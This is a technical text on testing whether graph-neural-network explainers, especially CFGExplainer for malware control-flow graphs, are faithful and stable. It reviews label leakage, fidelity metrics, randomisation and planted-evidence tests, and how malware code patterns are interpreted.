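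The engineer can also compare the two models on altered programs. In the earlier example, a decryption routine and a networking routine always occur together, and the target uses only the first. Deleting one routine at a time can reveal that a surrogate relies on the second, which agreement on intact programs can't. The engineer should report agreement separately for the deletions that change the target's label. Suppose 100 of 1,000 deletions do so, and the surrogate follows the target in 40 of those and in all of the other 900. Overall agreement is 94%, but agreement on the deletions that change the label is only 40%.

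Perfect agreement on every altered program would validate the scorer and Θc only as a pair. The analyst reads only the scores, which could still rank nodes badly because Θc can compensate.

### How a selector can signal the label

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied explainers with a similar design. A selector receives the whole input and chooses a few features to reveal. A predictor receives only those features and predicts the label. Training adjusts both networks together to predict the label accurately from as few features as possible.

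The selector is meant to reveal the most informative features. But it sees the entire input, so it can classify the input itself and encode the class in its choice of features. For images of handwritten digits, it could reveal one particular pixel for every 0, another for every 1, and so on. The predictor then only has to learn which pixel goes with which digit, regardless of the pixels' values.

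An existing method, L2X, came close to this. Using only one of an image's 784 pixels, it classified 96.0% of test digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model given the whole image. No single pixel contains enough information to distinguish ten digits, so the choice of pixel must have conveyed the answer.

Jethani and colleagues prove that this is the best solution under the training objective. The optimal selector reveals at most one feature per input if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalises each additional feature. They extend the argument to uncertain labels. With many features, there are enough possible selections for each to represent a different set of class probabilities.

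### Evidence that decides where to look

The same training objective can also omit a feature that matters for every input. Jethani and colleagues call this a control-flow feature, meaning one that determines which other features are relevant. The term has no special connection to control flow graphs.

In the synthetic data used by Jethani and colleagues, each input has eleven random numbers. If the eleventh is negative, the label depends on one group of the other numbers, and otherwise it depends on a different group. A good explanation has to include the eleventh number. But the selector can use that number to choose the relevant group and then pass on only the group, and the predictor can use the choice of group to determine which rule to apply. They prove that leaving out the deciding feature is optimal when the objective penalises the number of features.

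In practice, training doesn't always reach the optimum. Across three versions of the data, L2X, a second existing method called INVASE, and a jointly trained baseline selected the eleventh number for 24% to 62% of inputs, when they should have selected it for all of them.

A malware classifier could similarly use one block to identify the packer, the tool that compressed the program, and then check different places for evidence depending on the packer. An explanation that omits the packer block might contain good evidence but not show the analyst why the same evidence doesn't count in another program.

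### An evaluator that has never met the selector

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X. During training, they hide each feature with a probability of 50%, regardless of its value, and EVAL-X learns to predict the label from the rest. They then give it the features that the selector chose. EVAL-X has learned how feature values relate to the label, but it could not learn the selector's code because it was not trained on the selector's choices.

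The table shows the results on handwritten digits. REAL-X is the paper's own explainer, which trains its predictor on random selections, the same way the evaluator is trained. BASE-X is a version of REAL-X with joint training.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the separate evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
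| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls almost to the 10% expected from guessing. The most useful comparison is between BASE-X and REAL-X, because they differ mainly in how the predictor learns, and that difference changes the result by 30 percentage points.

The L2X figure needs some caution because the evaluator's output for an image with one visible pixel is an extrapolation. In its training images, each of the 784 pixels was hidden with a probability of 50%, which leaves about 392 visible, and almost always between 350 and 434. In practice it never trained on an image with only one. The conclusion about L2X still holds, since one pixel can't identify a digit, but the same problem could distort the score of a small explanation that does reflect the classifier.

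An evaluator retrained on the selector's own choices would avoid this mismatch but could learn the code, as *Don't be fooled* (2023) also notes. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows that simple encoding schemes can achieve the best possible score even with the random evaluator.

### A stricter definition of leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give a precise definition of the problem. In their example, two features are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum. The selector reveals the following:

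| First feature | Second feature | Label | What the predictor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | First feature = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Second feature = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Second feature = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The selector hides five of the eight values, yet the predictor can always get the sum right. Normally, if the first feature is 1, the sum is equally likely to be 1 or 2, but if this selector revealed that value, the sum must be 2. A selector has label leakage if, given the revealed values, knowing that it selected them changes the probability of the label. It has feature leakage if that knowledge changes the probabilities of the hidden values.

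Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values that selection reveals. They conclude that the remedy of Jethani and colleagues helps but does not solve the underlying problem.

By this standard, every top-20% list of blocks leaks, because it also shows that no hidden block contained anything that would have scored higher than the selected ones. This seems harmless when the scores measure what they should. The strict condition is therefore more useful for proving that a method can't encode labels than for catching one that does. The paper's own method satisfies the condition by revealing features one at a time, choosing each using only the values already revealed. The first choice therefore can't depend on the input, which suits a table with fixed columns better than a program whose blocks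 have no fixed positions.

### Green and violet nodes

The 2026 theorem described earlier concerns the same failure in self-explaining GNNs, which use an extractor to highlight part of the graph and a classifier to predict the label from that part.

Azzolin and colleagues illustrate the theorem with graphs of red and blue nodes connected at random. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which have no edges and don't affect the label. An extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then highlight the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier then outputs "positive" for violet and "negative" for green. It makes no mistakes, but an explanation such as "this graph is positive because of its violet node" is false. Another model could swap the roles of green and violet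 and be just as accurate, so the same explanation could accompany opposite labels.

A size penalty favors this solution. Suppose the penalty is λ times the share of nodes highlighted, and a graph has 60 blue, 40 red, one green and one violet node. Highlighting the violet node adds about 0.01λ to the loss, while highlighting all the blue nodes adds 0.59λ. Both solutions classify perfectly, so the false explanation has the lower loss.

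The theorem shows only that such solutions exist and are optimal, so Azzolin and colleagues also trained models in the ordinary way, with settings that favoured small explanations. On the red and blue graphs, some of the trained models highlighted the green and violet nodes. On graphs made from handwritten digits, one model design highlighted the digit and another highlighted background regions. Both were fairly accurate, at 95% and 87%, so a user could not tell from the accuracy figures that the second model was highlighting the background.

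### Which metrics reject false explanations

Azzolin and colleagues then tested fidelity metrics on explanations they knew were false because the highlighted nodes were uninformative, such as punctuation marks in graphs of tweets. For each metric, they calculated a rejection ratio, the share of explanations it marks as unfaithful. A sufficiency metric rejects an explanation if at least one of its allowed alterations outside the explanation changes the prediction or makes it highly uncertain. A necessity metric rejects an explanation if altering it can leave the prediction the same. For metrics that sample alterations, they allowed 50 attempts per graph.

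They also introduced a metric of their own, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). For a graph G, an explanation R and a model f, it is

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \,\subseteq\, G' \subseteq\, G} d\big(f(G),\, f(G')\big)$$

where d measures the difference between two predictions. EST keeps the whole explanation, adds back parts of the remaining graph in many combinations, and records the largest change. Their implementation adds back each remaining node with a probability of 50%, then does the same for the edges between the nodes it has kept.

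The table gives the range across three model designs. Higher is better, since every explanation was false.

| Dataset | Fid− | Fid+ | Robust Fid− | Replacing the rest with part of another graph | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 12–32% | 15–27% | 0–11% | 0–3% | 48–49% |
| Handwritten digits | 65–93% | 38–58% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 21–70% | 4–5% | 70–75% | 99% | 94–97% |
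| Tweets | 8–51% | 9–44% | 4–14% | 7–14% | 49–62% |

On MUTAG, Fid+ accepted about 95% of the false explanations. Necessity metrics are poorly suited to detecting this failure because the classifier does need the false explanation to make its prediction. Removing the green node removes the classifier's signal and changes its prediction, so the node appears to be important evidence.

Checking sufficiency as well doesn't always help. If only the green node remains, the graph has no red or blue nodes, and this tie counts as negative. The label stays the same and the extractor highlights green again, so the false explanation passes both tests. If only the violet node remains, the prediction changes to negative, so violet fails the sufficiency test.

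EST did much better overall but missed about half of the false explanations in two datasets. The red and blue graphs may show why. With 60 blue and 40 red nodes, keeping a random half of them reverses the majority or produces a tie 2.8% of the time, so 50 attempts have a 76% chance of exposing the false explanation. With 70 blue and 30 red nodes, 50 attempts have only a 0.2% chance. More attempts help when the two colors are closer in number, and in one test they raised EST's rejection ratio to about 65%.

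A metric could also get a high rejection ratio by rejecting everything. Azzolin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with explanations that contained all the relevant evidence, which a sufficiency metric should accept. EST rejected at most 7% of them. The metric that swaps in part of another graph rejected between 35% and 93%, so its 99% on MUTAG is unimpressive. They could run this check only on the red and blue graphs and the handwritten digits, where they knew what evidence was needed. EST's false alarm rate on molecules is therefore unknown, and could be substantial if the model responds erratically to broken molecules.

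A low rejection ratio doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. One model had a ratio of zero on the tweets because it highlighted the entire graph every time.

### How far the problem reaches CFGExplainer

CFGExplainer meets the main condition for these failures, because Herath and colleagues train its scorer and Θc together. But neither theorem covers it. Both assume that the selector makes hard choices and that the training objective rewards small selections, for example by penalizing the number of selected features. CFGExplainer multiplies embeddings by scores between 0 and 1, which hides nothing completely, and its loss has no such penalty. Training therefore doesn't reward the scorer for encoding the label in a single block. The scores could still encode the label, however, because the loss doesn't determine the ranking. Adding a size penalty to make the scores more selective would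 bring the method closer to the conditions of the theorems.

A second protection is that CFGExplainer scores each block from its own embedding, which covers only three hops. An isolated node with fixed features therefore has the same embedding and score in every program, so its score can't convey anything about the program. By contrast, the selectors of Jethani and colleagues receive the whole input. In the experiments of Azzolin and colleagues, every graph layer adds information from all nodes to each node's vector, so the vector of an isolated green node can reflect the number of red and blue nodes.

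Encoding is still possible over short distances. For example, if a routine start-up block lies within three hops of code typical of Zbot, its embedding contains traces of that code, and the scorer could give the block the top score in Zbot programs. An analyst who opened the block would find ordinary start-up instructions. The protection also disappears if the target has layers that connect every node to every other, as in some newer graph models.

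The strongest evidence for CFGExplainer is that Herath and colleagues tested its subgraphs on the original classifier. The surrogate Θc might learn to read a label encoded in the scores, but the original classifier's weights were fixed before the scorer existed. Its roughly 70% accuracy on the top 20% of blocks therefore can't come from such a code, although information left in the deleted blocks may have contributed.

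The green node shows one remaining gap in this evidence. A target must label even a nearly empty graph. If that label is "Lmir", nearly any small subgraph of an Lmir program may appear sufficient. The engineer can check this by running the target on a graph that contains only padding nodes, then interpret the sufficiency results for the family it returns with more caution.

EST would be a useful additional test and requires no changes to either network in CFGExplainer. The engineer keeps a program's top 20% of blocks, adds back a random half of the others, and runs the target on the result, repeating this 50 times. If a decisive block lies outside the explanation, each run has a 50% chance of removing it, so 50 runs will almost certainly expose it. If there are ten interchangeable copies of that block outside the explanation, only one run in 1,024 removes them all, and the chance of exposing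 them in 50 runs falls to 5%. Because EST records the largest change, a single graph unlike the target's training data can also cause it to reject an explanation. Random selections of the same size provide a baseline here too.

### Randomised weights and shuffled labels

An explanation of a classifier should change when the classifier does. Jethani and colleagues cite a 2018 finding by Adebayo and others that some explanations look acceptable even when the model has random weights or was trained on random labels. Such explanations must come from the input, the explainer or the viewer's expectations.

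To test CFGExplainer, the engineer can randomise all of the classifier's weights, recompute the embeddings and labels, train a new surrogate, and compare the new rankings with the originals. Two unrelated top-20% selections share 20% of their blocks on average. A much larger overlap suggests that the scores reflect something that doesn't depend on the trained weights, such as block size, because large instruction counts tend to produce large embeddings even in an untrained network.

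This test can be too easy to pass. A random target may give almost every program the same label, which leaves the surrogate with nothing to learn, and its scores will differ from the originals for that reason alone. A more demanding version keeps Φe and randomises only Φc, drawing new weights until several labels are common. The embeddings stay the same, but the labels depend on them differently. If the ranking hardly changes, the scorer is responding to the embeddings and not to how the target uses them.

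The overlap between surrogates trained on the *same* target from different random starts is a baseline for comparing surrogates of the original and randomised targets. If same-target surrogates share 60% of their top blocks, and surrogates for the original and randomised targets share 55%, little in the ranking is specific to the target.

The engineer can shuffle the labels used to train either the target or the surrogate. A new target trained on shuffled malware families has to memorise programs, and its explanations should differ from those of the properly trained target. If the engineer instead keeps the original target and shuffles the surrogate's training labels, the surrogate can't beat chance (about 8% with twelve equally common classes) on held-out programs. If it still fits its training programs perfectly, it can memorise so much that a low training loss on the real labels means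 little. If its ranking also resembles the original one, the real labels contributed little to the original ranking.

Scores that pass these tests are sensitive to the target and its labels, but they may still be wrong, because a scorer that encodes the label will also give different scores when the label changes.

### A fresh evaluator for programs

An engineer can adapt the evaluator of Jethani and colleagues by training a new graph classifier on programs with randomly deleted blocks, using the target classifier's predictions on the full programs as labels. The evaluator then predicts labels from CFGExplainer's subgraphs and from random subgraphs of the same size. The blocks have to be deleted before the graph layers, because those layers mix information between neighbouring blocks.

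A fixed deletion rate of 50% would cause the same mismatch with small explanations as it did for the digits. Drawing a new rate between 0% and 100% for each program covers all explanation sizes.

Azzolin and colleagues consider random deletion impractical for some graph tasks. If the task is to compare the numbers of red and blue nodes, deleting nodes can change the correct answer without changing the training label, so the evaluator is trained on contradictory examples. The same problem would arise with malware families that a classifier recognises by the number of certain blocks.

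Like the fine-tuned models in *GInX-Eval*, the evaluator shows whether the selected blocks contain information about the label, not whether the target uses it. It is mainly useful for interpreting failures. If the evaluator can recognise a subgraph but the target can't, the blocks are informative, and the target fails either because the subgraph's shape is unfamiliar or because the target relies on other blocks. If neither can recognise it, the scorer has probably selected poor evidence.

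### Planting evidence with a known answer

Real malware rarely comes with a list of the blocks that a classifier used, but an engineer can create a test case in which those blocks are known. Adding a pattern to the data isn't enough, because, as Rathee and colleagues point out, it isn't always clear that the GNN used a pattern planted in a synthetic graph.

Their solution for node classification starts with nodes that the model labels incorrectly. They connect each one to training nodes that share its correct label, retrain the model, and keep only the nodes that the model now labels correctly. This change is evidence that the model used the added edges, which they call decoys. They calculate precision (the share of the explanation that consists of decoys) and recall (the share of the decoys that the explanation includes).

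For malware, the engineer could insert the same five marker blocks into most training programs of one family, retrain the target classifier, and confirm that it uses them. Inserting the blocks into another family's program should switch its label to the marked family, and removing them should switch it back. The test should include only programs that pass both checks. If CFGExplainer then ranks four of the five marker blocks in the top 20 of a program's 1,000 blocks, recall is 0.8 and precision is 0.2. A random top 20 would contain 0.1 marker blocks on average.

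The same setup can test for label encoding. The engineer adds a few neutral blocks to every program in every family, some next to the marker (or where it would be, in programs without one) and others far from it. The distant blocks should never rank highly. If a neutral neighbour outranks the marker, the scorer is highlighting a block that carries the evidence only indirectly, as in the start-up example. To test for omitted control-flow features, the engineer can plant two markers and a switch block that determines which marker indicates the family, then check whether the explanation includes the switch.

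The planted evidence is compact, identical in every program and strongly tied to one label, so it is much easier to find than most real evidence. Failing the test therefore counts seriously against an explanation method, more than passing counts in its favor. A pass also applies only to the retrained classifier, which may behave differently from the one the analyst uses.

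## Testing whether the explanation is stable

If an engineer trains CFGExplainer twice on the same target classifier, the two scorers may select different blocks from the same program. An analyst who sees only one list can't tell whether they did. The engineer can check by repeating the explanation and changing one thing at a time, but whether a difference is an error depends on what changed.

### Four sources of variation

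| What changes | What stays the same | Should the explanation change? |
|---|---|---|
| The program's graph, slightly | Target and scorer | Very little, if the target's prediction and embeddings barely change |
| The surrogate's random starting weights | Program and target | No, apart from choices between interchangeable blocks |
| The target, retrained from a new random start | Program and type of explainer | Possibly, because the new target may use different blocks |
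| The explainer | Program and target | Possibly, because explainers can measure different things |

Herath and colleagues accept that two classifiers can make the same prediction from different nodes and so have different subgraphs. Retraining the target can therefore change the subgraph without indicating a fault in CFGExplainer. If the subgraph changes when only the surrogate is restarted, CFGExplainer is usually at fault, because the program and the target are the same.

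"Stability" can also mean how little an explainer's fidelity varies with the size of the explanation, as in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The explainer proposed in that paper gets an almost perfect stability score because its output doesn't depend on the size setting.

### Measuring overlap

Suppose a program has 100 blocks and two scorers each select a top 20%. If 12 of the 20 blocks are on both lists, the overlap is 60%. Two random selections would share 20 × 20/100 = 4 blocks on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. The overlap can be corrected for chance:

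$$\frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}} = \frac{12 - 4}{20 - 4} = 0.5$$

This measure is 0 when the overlap is at chance level and 1 when the lists are identical. Another common measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared blocks by the number of blocks that appear on at least one list. It gives 12/28 ≈ 0.43 for the same lists, so the engineer should state which formula they used.

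In Herath and colleagues' largest program, each top-20% list has 1,470 blocks, and two such lists would share about 294 by chance. An overlap of 338 blocks would be three standard deviations above chance, but 77% of the blocks in each list would still be missing from the other. The size of the overlap is therefore more useful than its statistical significance.

Two scorers can also agree for an uninteresting reason, such as both giving long blocks high scores. The engineer can check how much each list overlaps with a list of the longest blocks. Conversely, two scorers may select different blocks from the same routine, so it helps to count shared routines as well.

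### Slightly changed programs

In their 2025 malware study, Shokouhinejad and colleagues tested five explainers on slightly altered control flow graphs. They used 2,656 programs, 81% of them malicious, and a three-layer graph convolutional network that classified programs as benign or malicious with 94.7% accuracy. They made 20 altered copies of each graph, ten by removing random nodes and ten by removing random edges. For a graph with |X| nodes or edges, the number removed was

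$$|S| = \lceil \log|X| + 0.01\,|X| \rceil$$

With natural logarithms, this removes 6 blocks (6%) from a 100-block program and 83 (1.1%) from a 7,352-block program, so the test is harsher on small programs.

When a deletion removes evidence that the target needs, the explanation should change. Shokouhinejad and colleagues therefore kept only the copies with the same predicted label and a similar graph-level embedding. They defined similar embeddings as those with a cosine similarity below a threshold, which they varied from 0.01 to 0.03. Taken literally, this would keep only copies with very different embeddings, because cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The condition makes sense for cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so anyone reusing the method would need to use distance instead.

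They then explained each remaining copy $G'_i$, calculated its fidelity, and measured the range:

$$\Delta^+ = \max_i \text{Fid}^+(G'_i) - \min_i \text{Fid}^+(G'_i)$$

$\Delta^-$ is defined the same way for Fid−, and smaller values mean greater consistency. If Fid+ ranges from 0.55 to 0.63 across the copies, $\Delta^+$ is 0.08.

This measures whether the quality of the explanation is stable, without comparing the subgraphs themselves. An explainer could select one decryption routine in half the copies and a different routine in the other half, and still score perfectly if both routines had the same fidelity. An explainer whose subgraphs were equally useless in every copy would also score perfectly. The range also tends to grow with the number of copies, so comparisons are fair only with equal numbers of copies. If fidelity values were spread evenly over an interval, the values from two copies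 would span a third of it on average, and those from 20 copies would span 90%.

The best explainers for accuracy and fidelity were Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation (which passes only non-negative gradients back through the network) and Saliency (which uses the size of the gradient). PGExplainer came next in accuracy and GNNExplainer last, whether the subgraphs came from top-edge selection or Greedy Edge-wise Composition. Greedy Edge-wise Composition gave generally narrow ranges for Fid+ and somewhat wider ones for Fid−. Shokouhinejad and colleagues plot the ranges as shaded bands without giving their widths, so the differences between explainers are hard to judge. They didn't test CFGExplainer.

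The three leading methods also have an advantage in this test because, unlike GNNExplainer, they don't start from a random mask. GNNExplainer's results can therefore vary even when the graph doesn't change. Measuring their range over repeated runs on the unaltered graph would separate this variation from the effect of altering the graph.

### What the theoretical bounds guarantee

*Probing GNN Explainers* (Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, 2022) proves upper bounds on how unfaithful and how unstable some explanations can be. The proofs are for node classification and rely on Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function can magnify a change in its input.

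Unfaithfulness is the average change in the target network's predictions when the parts outside the explanation are dropped, taken over a node and slightly altered versions of it. This average has an upper bound, which is small if dropping those parts barely changes the node's embedding and the network can't magnify small changes much. The bound applies to explanations in general, but its value depends on the explanation and the network's weights.

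They prove stability bounds for only three methods:

- For plain gradients, the change in the explanation is at most a constant times the change in the node's features. The constant grows with the network's weights, and the activation function must have a Lipschitz constant.
- For GraphMASK, which learns which edges' messages each layer can do without, the change in an edge's score is at most a constant times the change in the embeddings of its two end nodes.
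- For GraphLIME, the limit depends on the matrix of similarities between nodes and on the noise added to the graph.

None of these stability bounds covers CFGExplainer, but the argument for GraphMASK also applies to a trained scorer. If the scorer's hidden layers use ReLU, a block's score changes by at most L times the change in its embedding. L is the product of the largest factors by which the three weight matrices can stretch a vector, divided by 4 because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. Suppose L is 2 and an alteration moves every embedding by at most 0.01. Each score then moves by at most 0.02, so two blocks can change places only if their scores were within 0.04 of each other. This guarantee covers a single round of scoring by one trained scorer, since retraining can change both L and the scores.

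Agarwal and colleagues also measured instability directly. For each explainer, they kept the top 25% of edges or features and calculated how much the selection changed after a small alteration. Two random selections of that size differ on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the items, almost exactly the score of their random-edge baseline. The table shows some results for a graph of credit card customers and a citation network. Lower is better in every column.

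| Method | Instability, credit | Unfaithfulness, credit | Instability, citations | Unfaithfulness, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.376 | 0.020 | 0.378 | 0.431 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.376 | 0.430 |
| PGExplainer | 0.364 | 0.028 | 0.381 | 0.338 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.156 | 0.283 | 0.270 | 0.413 |
| GraphMASK | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.125 | 0.586 |

GNNExplainer's selections before and after the alteration overlapped no more than random selections would. GraphMASK was by far the most stable method on both datasets, but on the citation network it was the least faithful, worse than random edges, so stability does not guarantee faithfulness.

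On the node-classification datasets tested, GraphLIME and PGM-Explainer as a group were more stable than the gradient and perturbation methods. Both fit a new, readable model to each prediction, whereas CFGExplainer does not, so this result doesn't imply that surrogates in general are stable.

### Restarting on the same graph

Di Mauro and colleagues ran GNNExplainer five times on each graph, with 100 optimisation steps per run, and the edge rankings from different runs were often only weakly correlated. In a separate pilot, they tried up to 1,600 steps and the rankings never stabilised, so more computation does not reliably fix the problem.

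Explainers that learn from many graphs also vary between runs. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao et al., 2023) ran two explainers five times on a classifier of mutagenic molecules and compared the top six edges. Two runs differed by an average of 4.78 edges for GNNExplainer and 3.42 for PGExplainer. If each replaced edge counts twice, once as missing and once as extra, PGExplainer replaced about 1.7 of its six edges from one run to the next.

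Their remedy is to train the explainer to preserve the prediction and also keep the subgraph's embedding close to the full graph's. The best version made PGExplainer's explanations more stable, reducing the difference to 1.15 edges. It also made them more accurate, raising the chance of ranking a known correct edge above an incorrect one from 83.7% to 95.9%.

A trained CFGExplainer always gives the same ranking for the same program because only its training is random. Getting the same ranking twice is therefore no evidence that the explanation is stable. Herath and colleagues don't report results from repeated training, so it is unknown how much their 70.6% accuracy would vary between training runs.

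Explanations may vary considerably between training runs. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, trained self-explaining classifiers from different random starts and got inconsistent explanations. They attribute this to training that only weakly favors small explanations, which allows redundant edges that differ between runs. CFGExplainer's published loss does not favor small explanations at all. Tai, Zhong and colleagues also found that redundancy is hard to eliminate, but that combining the explanations from several runs reduces the harm.

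A year later, Tai and colleagues proposed a check that needs no retraining. It feeds the model's explanation back into the model to get a second score for each edge, then lowers the edge's original score in proportion to the difference between the two. This improved explanations while adding about 4–6% to the computation, and it also helped when combined with averaging over several runs. An engineer could adapt it to CFGExplainer by comparing scores before and after the first round of pruning. In the earlier ten-block example, block b's score fell by 0.41, from 0.85 to 0.44, after its neighbours i and j were pruned. Multiplying 0.85 by 1 − 0.41 gives about 0.50, which moves b from second place to sixth. This correction would be a mistake if the target relied on the combination of b, i and j.

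### Retraining the target

Retraining changes the target's weights, but it may also change its accuracy and predictions. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) controls for these effects in text classification. The experiment starts with 200 copies of a language model, fine-tuned with the same settings but different random seeds. It keeps only models whose accuracy doesn't differ significantly and texts that all those models label the same way. The explainer has no random component, so any remaining differences in the explanations come from the models.

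CFGExplainer has a random component, so the engineer needs several surrogates for each target. Training five surrogates for each of five targets would take about 55 hours at the speed Herath and colleagues report. As in the test with randomised weights, the baseline is the overlap between surrogates for the same target. If surrogates for different targets overlap clearly less than that, the targets probably use different evidence.

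An explanation may also be unreliable if it stays the same when the classifier uses different evidence. Zhao and colleagues trained one classifier on graphs where only a small pattern indicated the class, and another on graphs where the background did too. The second classifier's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 76.5% when the background became uninformative, so it had clearly used the background. PGExplainer nevertheless ranked pattern edges above background edges about equally often for both classifiers (71% and 75% of the time). With the embedding remedy, it did so 80% of the time for the first classifier and 27% for the second.

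The drop reveals the bias but may make it look larger than it is. The background matched the class in only 80% of the second classifier's training graphs, so the classifier must also have used the patterns to reach 99.4% accuracy on similar graphs.

### Agreement among explainers

Shokouhinejad and colleagues also combined the rankings of their two best explainers, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, with a method they call RankFusion:

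1. Replace each explainer's edge weights with ranks.
2. If an edge's two ranks differ by less than a threshold, give it the larger one. The threshold is a percentage of the number of edges.
3. Otherwise, use the rank from whichever explainer is more accurate at that subgraph size.

The method keeps the edges with the highest combined values, which implies that larger numbers mean more important edges. Suppose a program has 1,000 edges, the threshold is 100, and Integrated Gradients is more accurate than Guided Backpropagation. An edge ranked 900 by Integrated Gradients and 950 by Guided Backpropagation gets a combined value of 950. If the ranks, in the same order, are 900 and 300, the edge gets 900. If they are 300 and 900, it gets 300.

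In RankFusion, therefore, the less accurate explainer can only raise an edge's value, and by less than the threshold. This may be why the target's accuracy on the combined subgraphs was higher than on either explainer's own at every size, but only modestly higher than with Integrated Gradients alone. Shokouhinejad and colleagues conclude that RankFusion also makes explanations more stable, but they describe comparing it with its two components only on accuracy.

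Agreement between these two explainers would be weak evidence that either is correct, because both use gradients of the same network and can share the same errors. Agreement between a gradient method and a deletion test is more informative, but both may favour blocks with many connections, whether or not the target model relies on them. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) similarly treat combining explanations as working in some cases and failing in others.

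Two explainers can disagree without either being wrong. One may look for a sufficient subgraph and the other for a necessary one, or one may delete edges while the other silences them. The most useful check is whether the blocks they agree on preserve the target's prediction better than the same number of top blocks from the best single explainer.

### How many restarts to run

Three restarts are enough to reveal a serious problem but too few to measure it. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) warns that a standard deviation from three random seeds gives only the order of magnitude of the noise. Five restarts are reasonable during development, and ten are better for rankings that analysts will use.

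Using ten surrogates instead of five is most justified for large programs. If the scorers chose their top 20% at random, about 49 of 7,352 blocks would appear on at least four of five lists, but fewer than one would appear on at least eight of ten. Training ten surrogates one after another takes about 22 hours at the reported speed. Explaining a program with all ten takes 39 minutes, slightly less than one GNNExplainer run.

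Before comparing the rankings, the engineer should discard any surrogate that agrees poorly with the target on held-out programs, using a cut-off chosen in advance. The analyst can then see how many of the remaining scorers selected each block. For a 100-block program, the display might be based on a table like this one, with invented numbers:

| Block | Lists containing the block | Median rank | Display |
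|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 of 10 | 2 | Dark |
| 37 | 9 of 10 | 6 | Dark |
| 52 | 5 of 10 | 23 | Light, marked as an alternative to 81 |
| 81 | 5 of 10 | 25 | Light, marked as an alternative to 52 |
| 66 | 2 of 10 | 48 | Hidden by default |

A simple cut-off can discard interchangeable evidence. If every list contains exactly one of blocks 52 and 81, they may be interchangeable, but keeping only blocks that appear on at least eight lists would remove both. The engineer can test whether they are interchangeable by deleting each block separately and then both together. If the target's prediction changes only when both are missing, the engineer should present them to the analyst as a pair.

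The dark blocks form a new subgraph that no single scorer selected, so the engineer needs to measure its fidelity separately. If the target doesn't predict its original label from the dark blocks alone, the engineer can add the light blocks, starting with those that appear in the most lists, and record the point at which the target predicts that label again.

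## Using the subgraph to inspect a classifier

An analyst may want to use the explanatory subgraph for triage, to decide which code to read first. An engineer may instead want to audit the classifier by checking whether it relies on sound evidence. Suppose a classifier labels programs as Zbot because most Zbot samples in its training data came from the same compiler. A faithful explanation will highlight that compiler's start-up code, which helps the engineer find the flaw but wastes the analyst's time on harmless code.

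An explainer might also help the analyst but would hide the fault from the engineer if it highlighted encryption loops in every program, regardless of what the classifier used. Good results in triage are therefore weak evidence about the classifier, and an audit has to test the classifier directly.

### Reading CFGExplainer's top blocks

Herath and colleagues chose 11 to 15 programs from each of their eleven malware families and read the assembly code in the top 20% of blocks. They looked for suspicious instruction patterns and used the names of the Windows functions in those blocks to infer what each program does. The table lists the three patterns and a harmless source for each.

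| Pattern | Their interpretation | Families with a published example | Possible innocent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two different registers, or of a register and a constant | Encryption or decryption of hidden code or data | Bifrose, Hupigon, Lmir, Swizzor, Vundo, Zbot | Checksums, hashing and ordinary encryption |
| Instructions that do nothing, such as copying a register to itself | Delaying execution or disguising the code | Bagle, Vundo | Padding that compilers insert to align code |
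| Use of the EAX register immediately after a function call | Tampering with the function's return value | All except Hupigon and Vundo | A compiler reusing the register |

Herath and colleagues' most detailed finding concerns Ldpinch, a malware family that steals passwords. Its top-ranked blocks include calls that create a new process, two threads and a pipe, which is a channel for passing data between processes. One thread sends data from the pipe over the network, and the other writes data received from the network to the pipe. They conclude that Ldpinch tries to control the data arriving at the network socket.

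### Problems with this interpretation

The patterns are common in harmless programs. Functions in 32-bit Windows programs usually leave their return value in EAX, and a compiler can reuse the register once the program no longer needs that value. In the Bifrose example, the program calls `Sleep`, which pauses execution and returns nothing, and then loads a process handle into EAX, so the load doesn't tamper with a return value.

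The Swizzor example of this pattern is a call to `SEH_prolog`. The name matches a helper routine that Microsoft's compiler uses to set up exception handling, so this is probably ordinary compiler output. *GAGE*, by Saqib, Fung and colleagues, interprets similar code in the opposite way, listing exception-handling code among the features typical of benign programs. It explains a different malware classifier using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate subgraphs and keeps the best ones.

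They also list security cookies, which are values a program puts on the stack to detect buffer overflows. Microsoft's compiler typically loads the cookie into a register and XORs it with another register. By the criterion in the table, this protective code would count as a sign of malware.

The Lmir and Vundo examples are harder to dismiss. The Lmir code XORs a byte with a value from a table, which looks like decoding. The Vundo code mixes instructions that do nothing with ordinary ones, which alignment padding doesn't explain. But the published examples don't show how many programs or blocks contain each pattern.

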